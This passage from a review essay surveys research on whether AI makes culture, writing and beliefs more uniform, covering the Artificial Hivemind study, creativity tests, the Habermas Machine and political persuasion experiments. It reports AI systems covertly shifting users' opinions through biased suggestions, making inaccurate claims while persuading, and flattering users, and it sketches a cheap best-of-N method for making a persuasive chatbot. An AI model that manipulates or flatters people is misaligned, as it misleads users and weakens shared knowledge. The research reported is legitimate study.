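Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models belong with two older kinds of invention, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use information that others have gathered. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines them as technologies that change how culture passes from mind to mind. Electricity doesn't meet this definition, even though it changed culture. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, summarise what many people know and do, so that strangers can coordinate. For example, when a bad harvest raises the price of flour, a baker has reason to use less of it, even if she has never heard about the harvest.

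On this account, a large model does both jobs. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

Every such summary leaves something out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to have blind spots too, mostly about rare or new situations, because developers train them to do well on average.

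On this view, AI can still do harm. Print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the 18th and 19th centuries, and Farrell and colleagues say that classing AI with them implies a greater potential impact. They leave open whether AI will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life deadeningly uniform, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues also worry about how the money will be divided. Writers and distributors need each other, but each side gains if the other works cheaply, and a few companies that own the models could keep most of the benefit.

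Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, add an example about power from 19th-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades to create a national market. People could then buy grain without inspecting it. But grain elevator owners could mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. If a language model reduced a minority's history to one bland sentence, that minority would be in a similar position.

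This history is partly reassuring because people built institutions to limit the damage, such as editing, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that none of these appeared without a sustained effort. Most also took generations, so the history offers little reassurance if AI will change culture faster than people can respond, as Kulveit and colleagues think it will.

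The claim that models are not agents is also a weaker answer to the fear of disempowerment than it seems, because harmful ideas, like viruses, can spread without having intentions. Farrell and Shalizi even write that markets and bureaucracies devoured older, more intimate forms of social life and are regularly indifferent to the fates of individuals, and Kulveit and colleagues could fully agree with that description.

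The two sides disagree more about whether culture will continue to need people. Farrell and colleagues argue that people supply the new beliefs, values and goals, without which a cultural technology has nothing to pass on. In March 2025 they judged that AI systems that try to find things out for themselves were still very far from human abilities. This part of their case is the most likely to become outdated as AI progresses, because developers now build agents on top of the same models.

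### Carrying culture and taking part in it

According to 刘, Sourati and others object that generative AI actively shapes information, whereas earlier technologies only carried it. A printing press, for example, copies whatever the printer sets in type. James Evans, who co-wrote the article with Farrell, now says something similar. Guilbeault, Evans and colleagues still call AI a cultural and social technology, but also describe it as "a new actor rewriting" culture and expect it to bring evolutionary dynamics with no precedent in human history.

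The objection works well against the comparison with print but less well against the comparison with bureaucracy. Technologies such as bureaucracy have long taken part in culture. Farrell and Shalizi draw on the anthropologist James Scott, who described how official simplifications, such as census categories, can reshape a society to fit them or provoke resistance. They also quote Simon DeDeo's 2017 remark that machine-aided predictors of a social system are "also participants" in it.

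Language models differ from earlier cultural technologies in that they can compose text. In a government office, people wrote each category and applied it, and any of them could have objected. When a newspaper prints a rumour, a reporter and an editor have each had a chance to drop it. When one AI system writes a story and another passes it on, perhaps no person has had that chance. How much this matters depends on how often AI systems exchange material without a person reading it.

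### Social media came first

Another doubt is about timing, because recommendation systems were already choosing much of what people saw, and adjusting to how they reacted, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Farrell and Shalizi treat these systems as closely related to language models, since both work from compressed representations of people and their output. They suggest that a platform's predictions about which video someone wants next may gradually change how that person sees herself.

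In one respect, social media's recommendation models have a tighter feedback loop with culture than language models do. They are cheap to update, so companies can do it often, while frontier language models are so expensive to train that companies train new ones only at long intervals. If the danger lies in machines and culture reshaping each other, that process began earlier with social media and still happens faster there.

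That comparison holds for training, but language models can also change faster in other ways. A developer can rewrite a chatbot's hidden instructions at once, and a system that searches the live web can pick up new material without training, as AI Overviews did with the glue recipe. A platform with a language model could also produce more of whatever holds attention, while a recommender can only promote what somebody has already made.

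If social media feeds had already distorted culture by 2022, generative AI could be making an existing problem worse. The feeds may also have caused part of any cultural change since then, which makes the evidence on AI's effects harder to interpret.

### The demand for falsehood

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that more false stories would matter only if people wanted more than they could already find, and that there is little sign of this. People who fear for shared knowledge usually start from how easy AI makes fabrication, but the paper points out that it was already easy. The average internet user sees very little misinformation. Most of it reaches a small, vocal group who seek it out and who have strong partisan loyalties or little trust in institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt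 countries. Attention is also limited, so additional false stories have no effect if nobody reads them.

Simon and colleagues make much the same argument about the quality of misleading content. Photoshop has let people make convincing fakes for decades, yet fact-checkers still struggle more with cropped pictures and old photographs in new contexts, which are enough to mislead people. AI can also help reliable journalists. Citing earlier work, Simon and colleagues say that for the harm to outweigh this help, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content.

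The range depends on how rare misleading content is. If one item in 100 that people read is misleading, that item would need a 99% gain to match a 1% gain for the reliable ones. If one item in 20 is misleading, it would need a 19% gain. But the calculation counts every item equally, and one false rumour during a bank run could do more damage than a year of accurate football results could offset.

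Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the question in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), after a period in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They conclude that the predicted AI disaster did not happen in the 2024 elections, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. Mass persuasion is hard with any tool. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also think a video's source matters more than its production quality, so a shaky phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from a stranger. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, similarly forecasts that AI will probably reinforce people's existing habits more than it transforms how they understand politics.

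The sceptics have conceded some points. In 2023 they set aside as speculation the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, but in 2025 Simon and Altay list relationships with AI among six concerns. They also accept that talking with a language model can change opinions, including belief in conspiracy theories, though they point out that the study participants were paid. According to an article on Brewminate, Altay has since said that the effects in newer experiments with voters were "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns. These findings are compatible with the argument about attention, because they concern people who are already paying attention.

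Chatbots' own mistakes are a bigger problem for the argument. In 2023 Simon and colleagues mostly left them out, because they saw no clear way for errors given to well-meaning users to become a significant risk to society. But someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine is not looking for a falsehood, so low demand for falsehoods does not protect her. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that chatbots were spreading false information at twice the rate of a year earlier. Developers had made them decline fewer questions and let them search the web. NewsGuard's figure comes from a benchmark, so it does not measure how often ordinary users get a false answer, but it does show that the supply of falsehoods can rise without any rise in demand.

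People's habits have limited AI's effect so far. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, but they expect trust in the models to grow as accuracy improves.

Demand isn't fixed, either. It depends on whom people trust and which group they belong to, both parts of culture that AI might change. Simon and colleagues credit journalists, fact-checkers and experts with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies, and they admit that the effects could be worse elsewhere. That protection will weaken if chatbots take readers and income from newsrooms, which is the conflict between producers and distributors that Farrell and colleagues describe. Even if the argument about demand is entirely right, it concerns only accuracy, not variety or control.

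### The wish to be different

Acerbi observes that small new cultures kept forming during globalisation, which suggests that variety can return even if AI makes culture more uniform. 刘 proposes that this happens because people want to be distinctive, most of all when they worry that others will mistake their words for a machine's.

If this is right, uniformity partly corrects itself. A style loses its appeal as it becomes common, so the more chatbot prose there is, the greater the reward for sounding different. In evolutionary terms, rare variants have an advantage, which stops any single variant from taking over completely. However, 刘 does not measure how strong the urge to sound different is, and that urge competes with the convenience of accepting what the model suggests.

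It also works only on what people notice, so it probably protects style better than it protects the choice of facts, arguments or problems to work on. And it is weak where people aren't trying to impress anyone, such as when they prepare a tax return.

Farrell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately design for variety. Several models could represent different perspectives and debate one another, or a model could look for gaps between fields that no single expert has noticed. They concede that developers have mostly trained models to provide routine information as helpful assistants.

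### Machines that help people agree

The most hopeful version of this view is that AI could improve how groups reason, as elections and scientific journals once did. The evidence for this comes largely from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), in which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine and tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

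In the main experiments, groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to one another directly. Each round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election to choose which ones to show.
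4. The members ranked these statements and privately criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the members ranked those too.

In a separate comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and were promised a generous bonus, but they were not professionals.

Groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on the two sides of a question, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides moves a group's score by 40, so the rise equals roughly one net change of side in every five groups. Agreement did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions, so exposure to other views cannot explain the result.

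The machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight, on average, as their share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of their groups, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, after they had criticised the first. Even so, people's views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. To check whether the model was pushing everyone its own way, the researchers looked for a link between the slant of the statements and the direction people moved, and found no significant one. They conclude that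 bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. That is a little stronger than the evidence allows, because the test could have missed a modest effect.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to the AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had won, so the convergence may come from the procedure itself. The AI's advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and might one day serve hundreds of people at once, though nobody tested it on groups that large. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* uses the example of American kidney transplants to show why speed would help. Patients, doctors and other experts took 20 years to work out a fairer rule for allocating kidneys through rounds of public consultation.

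The experiment measured agreement, and people can agree on something false. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The result could even count as a loss of variety, since in one set of groups the share that ended up unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement they still have. That is a good answer about the statements, but the members' own positions also moved closer together.

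Others question the idea of deliberation behind the system. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, complain that research on improving democracy with AI often relies on strong, unstated assumptions about how democracy works. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate. People who only write to a machine have little chance to form such relationships, and they miss tone of voice and facial expression. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* also raises a fairness problem. The model that predicts each person's ranking may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English, so their votes in the simulated election could be wrong.

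The Habermas Machine also differs from the chatbots most people use. Its developers trained it to serve a whole group, and the members could vote on what it wrote and make it try again. An ordinary chatbot answers one person at a time, and nobody else sees the answer or can criticise it.

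## Does AI use make people's work and thinking more alike?

People can become more alike in their wording, their ideas or their beliefs, and each of these can happen without the others. Two neighbours who use the same chatbot to polish their letters to the council may still want opposite things. Most studies of AI and variety measure wording, fewer measure ideas, and very few measure beliefs.

### Answers from different models

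In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 requests from real chatbot users that had many possible good answers and gave each request to 25 language models, 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family produced an identical motto for a self-help page, and models from different companies, DeepSeek and OpenAI, both described a set of iPhone cases with the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

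The best-known result came from a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 answers and saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested this example on 15 newer models and on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 models. They had a language model label each answer by what it compared time to. Of the new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Of the shared answers, 90.2% compared it to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. The rest made many rarer comparisons, such as to a glacier or a candle. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues write only of two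 "visually prominent regions" in the plot.

The models' answers still show little variety after the correction. The new answers that gave a single metaphor were slightly less diverse than an even split between two metaphors (an effective number of about 1.86).

### What a similarity score measures

Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*, or *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

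The models do converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated texts suggests. The score of 0.1 comes from comparing, for example, a blurb for an invented religion with a paragraph about extra oxygen in the air. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a rough length and a tone even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

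Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements has a similar problem. They took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that these typically came from about eight of the 25 models. The answers would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 varied writers answering the same question.

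The similarity scores can also be plainly wrong about meaning. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026), a multilingual embedding model gave "emphasize" a lower score with its direct Dutch translation, "beklemtonen" (0.47), than with a Dutch verb meaning "to finish" (0.65).

More fundamentally, the Hivemind study never measured how varied people's own answers are. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a large group of people might often use that metaphor too.

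Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people:

- list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork;
- starting from a given word, write up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind;
- name ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

Everyone answers the tests in the same format, so shared habits of phrasing affect the scores less than they would in a story. For the main statistics, Wenger and Kenett used seven models from seven developers, because models from one developer might be unusually similar. Individually, the models matched or beat the people on originality, but as a group their answers were much more alike than the people's. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the people's.

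This is better evidence about ideas than the time metaphors are. But the tests are still very different from writing a novel or planning a school, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models have not obviously become more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different developers' models (1 minus the similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test of uses for an object, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests from the Hivemind study. Patel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Each model answered each request once, and the researchers haven't yet ruled out that the answers mainly became more alike in length or layout. Layout could matter a good deal on the object test, because they scored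 each model's whole list of uses as a single text.

Better prompts solve part of the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the embeddings spread out. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026), which used a different task, also found that certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

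### Work that people do with AI

People can change, combine or ignore what a model suggests, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this by having 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were more similar to one another than those written without AI ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, and it resembles the case of the two firms that share a hiring algorithm.

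Later reviews pooled experiments of this kind. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found a large drop of 0.86 standard deviations in the diversity of ideas when people worked with AI. That estimate rests on only six results from 1,017 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33. The 2026 review by de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 results from its 19 studies. A conference paper on the same data, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations.

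If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an effect of 0.334 means a randomly chosen similarity score from the AI-assisted work is higher than one from the unassisted work about 59% of the time. With no effect it would be 50%, and with the earlier review's estimate about 73%. An effect of this size would be hard to notice in any one person's work, but it could matter if it affected millions of people in the same direction.

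PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect in quasi-experiments outside the laboratory. They compare the effect to what psychologists call fixation, in which people who have seen an example find it harder to think of something different. With AI, many people see similar examples at the same time. Only some of the studies retested people after they stopped using AI, so the average mostly describes what people make while using it and is weaker evidence about how they think without it.

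The loss of diversity seems to be larger when nobody edits the AI's output. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. Even the smallest difference is slightly larger than de Rooij and Biskjaer's average for people working with AI. This may be because people reject or rework much of a model's output, but the tasks vary too much to be sure.

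An average across all users also hides which group's writing moves towards the other's. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), the autocomplete study of Indian and American writers, randomly assigned 118 participants to write about their cultural practices and values with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indians' style towards Western norms. They also raised the Americans' productivity more, and the Indians had to put in more effort for a similar benefit.

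Random assignment makes this good evidence that the suggestions caused the change, at least while people were using them. But the study is small, with perhaps 30 people in each of its four groups. It also doesn't show whether the suggestions pull writing toward Western culture in particular or toward whichever culture supplied most of the training text. Researchers could test this by giving American writers a model trained mostly on Indian writing.

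### Published writing since ChatGPT

Experiments like these can't show whether public writing has changed. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) examines that question using more than 880,000 texts. Its main finding is that AI reduces the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Variance measures how widely texts differ from their average, so a lower figure means that fewer writers are unusually plain or elaborate.

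This figure is easy to misread because it comes from an experiment in which three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. The main results cover twelve combinations of source, model and instruction. The variance fell significantly in ten of them. It rose in one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of scientific papers.

The result therefore shows roughly what would happen if a model rewrote everything. If writers used a model for one text in five, and this cut the variance among those texts by 30% without changing their average, the variance of the whole collection would fall by only 6%. It could rise if the model also made those texts more complex on average, because the collection would then mix two kinds of writing.

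Rewriting mostly preserved meaning, at least as measured by embeddings, with 87% of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 in similarity to the original. But the models removed some information about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess traits such as age group, gender and political affiliation from people's writing. On rewritten texts, its accuracy score dropped by about six points out of 100 on average, though it still beat chance. Its new mistakes were also skewed, for example towards wrongly guessing that authors were older, male or Democrats. People who want privacy may welcome some of this loss, but it would leave a psychologist with less evidence when looking for signs of depression in people's writing.

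The researchers tracked Reddit stories, computer science preprints and local news from the Patch sites month by month from 2018. The variance in writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The preprints had already been growing more uniform, but their variance then fell more than twice as fast.

It is less clear whether AI caused these declines. The researchers tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the variance in later ones. It did for the preprints and Reddit, but the Reddit test used the previous 20 months of AI use in a series of only 83 months, so that result could easily be a coincidence. The test found no significant link for Patch, which was also the only source whose variance dropped suddenly when ChatGPT came out. That seems too early for many local journalists to have adopted it. Sourati and colleagues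 suggest that professional editing may protect news writing from AI's influence, but something else may have changed at Patch.

Scientific articles may have grown more alike in content as well as style. 刘 describes a study of more than 400,000 articles in the Web of Science database, which found that after ChatGPT's release, researchers published more articles each and the articles became more similar in both content and style. This is one of the few results about content from outside an experiment. But many researchers also began to study AI in those years, so the articles may have become more similar partly because more of them were about the same subject.

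### Words that models favour

Juzek counted individual words instead. For each of 34 languages, Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences to complete and compared its endings with the human-written ones. In English, 5,180 of the model's endings contained "emphasize", versus 16 of the human-written ones. Verbs with this meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including several unrelated to English.

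Juzek then looked at how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the model and people had used equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became 25.5% more common in English and 88.9% more common in Romanian, but they became rarer in eight languages, falling 33.2% in Persian. In ten languages with records back to 2012, the frequency of a selection of these words was fairly stable for a decade, then rose after 2022.

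Juzek describes these findings as correlational. The mix of news sites in the data changed from year to year, which might explain some of the rises and falls. The size of the effect also depends on how many words one counts. With 50 words per language instead of 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

A word can also become more common without making anyone's writing more uniform. If reporters who always wrote "said" now sometimes write "emphasized", their vocabulary has grown. Juzek cites a study of English news that found more words typical of language models but no clear evidence of homogenisation. Models also differ in which words they overuse. GPT's overused words closely matched those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only loosely matched those of Google's Gemini, so people who use different models might pick up different habits.

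Juzek also cites studies that found AI-favoured words becoming more common in spoken English, including unscripted speech. People don't read unscripted remarks from a chatbot's draft, so if AI caused the change, they have learned the words and now pass them on themselves. But they could also have picked them up from a trend that began before ChatGPT.

According to other research that Juzek cites, the most conspicuous AI words may decline once they attract public attention, while less conspicuous ones keep rising. This pattern is consistent with 刘's report that people avoid words that sound like AI. It also means that counting the most conspicuous words will increasingly understate how much people use AI.

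### From wording to beliefs

None of these measurements covers people's beliefs. The experiments on assisted work come closest because they compare ideas, but a person can list the same uses for a fork as everyone else and still hold unusual beliefs.

People's choices may be better evidence than their wording of whether AI makes them think alike. Columbia Business School professor Sandra Matz argues in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that AI homogenises decisions, because a model asked to recommend a film or a paint colour tends to give the most predictable answer. If people follow such advice, their choices will become more alike. Their beliefs will converge only if AI also changes their minds, which some experiments with writing assistants suggest it can do.

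A direct test would follow people with and without AI over several years and ask both groups about issues they now disagree about. If AI makes beliefs more alike, the AI users' answers should converge more than the other group's. The two groups would have to be similar at the start, since people who choose to use AI may already think alike.

Researchers would also need a comparison group that doesn't use AI, and such people are getting harder to recruit online. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they didn't use them as a baseline. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants as suspected bots. They also repeated part of their analysis with older answers that other researchers had collected in person, before chatbots were common. If participants secretly use AI, the supposedly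 human answers will be more uniform than answers people wrote themselves. The measured gap between people and models could then shrink even while AI was making people more alike.

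## Do AI systems change beliefs across a population?

Persuasion experiments measure beliefs directly, which studies of wording cannot do. In a typical experiment, people rate how far they agree with a political statement, exchange messages with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. The results are strong evidence that AI can change a person's mind, but much weaker evidence about its effect on a whole country, where many people never have such a conversation and those who do also hear other arguments.

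### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Afterwards, people's agreement with those positions, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 9.4 points higher than that of people who had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a difference of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

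In these experiments, giving a model information about the person so that it could tailor its arguments increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points, although such tailoring is a common fear. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also developed a cheap method for making a model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the first model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore run a persuasive chatbot, and the safeguards on the big companies'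 models wouldn't stop it.

The most persuasive instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. But the models' claims became less accurate as they made more of them. Across all the experiments, an automated checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under other instructions and 62% when it was told to supply a lot of facts. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make things up increased its false claims but not its persuasiveness.

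A year later, the same researchers tested AI against expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than every group. The shifts below are relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

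| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The comparison was slightly unfair to the humans, who could not paste in prepared text. It also covered only typed conversations between strangers, so a friend or a doctor might do better.

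People were poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is bad for shared knowledge because accuracy then depends largely on whoever trains and instructs the model.

The AI could also change what people did, at least when little was at stake. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

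Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also had little effect in the British experiments, but a conversation there was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In a study of 4,829 people, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages can also persuade people on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

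### Candidates and conspiracies

Views of a candidate are usually harder to shift than views of a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI dialogues could shift views of candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and stick to facts.

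The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. These are average shifts, and most participants would still have voted as before. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

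The same persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A 2026 preprint led by Costello reports that models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. Whether a model makes people's beliefs more or less accurate therefore depends on the instructions it is given.

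How persuasive a model is also depends on whether people trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus view among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. By contrast, research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. A reputation for bias may therefore protect people from AI persuasion better than a label does, but it would also make their misconceptions harder for AI to correct.

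### Influence without an argument

People can also pick up opinions from a model that never argues with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favoring one side. The suggestions changed both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

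beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises a larger follow-up from 2026, with 2,582 people. Again, the writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and by more than when people simply read a biased text. The topics included the death penalty and whether people with criminal convictions should vote. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Most of the writers didn't notice the influence. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that this was "the subtlest of manipulations".

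One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. If so, even a suggestion the writer rejects can have an effect, because she has spent time thinking about it instead of an idea of her own.

The researchers chose the assistant's bias in these experiments. A commercial assistant may have no consistent view on the death penalty, so the experiments show what a biased assistant could do rather than what current assistants are doing. The researchers also measured attitudes soon after the task, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

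People also defer to AI on less political questions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their minds in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) found an effect even when people never saw the AI's prediction. Participants could take a guaranteed dollar and a second box, or only the second box. The second box held three dollars if an AI had predicted that they would leave the dollar, and nothing otherwise. Although its contents were already fixed, more than 40% gave up the dollar, compared with 15% to 26% when a random process had filled the box. Predictions by human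 experts had a somewhat larger effect in a related test, so this deference isn't specific to AI.

### Flattery and delusion in ordinary use

For most chatbot users, flattery is a more likely problem than deliberate persuasion, because no one has told their chatbot to persuade them. Researchers call this flattery sycophancy, and training on people's ratings can encourage it.

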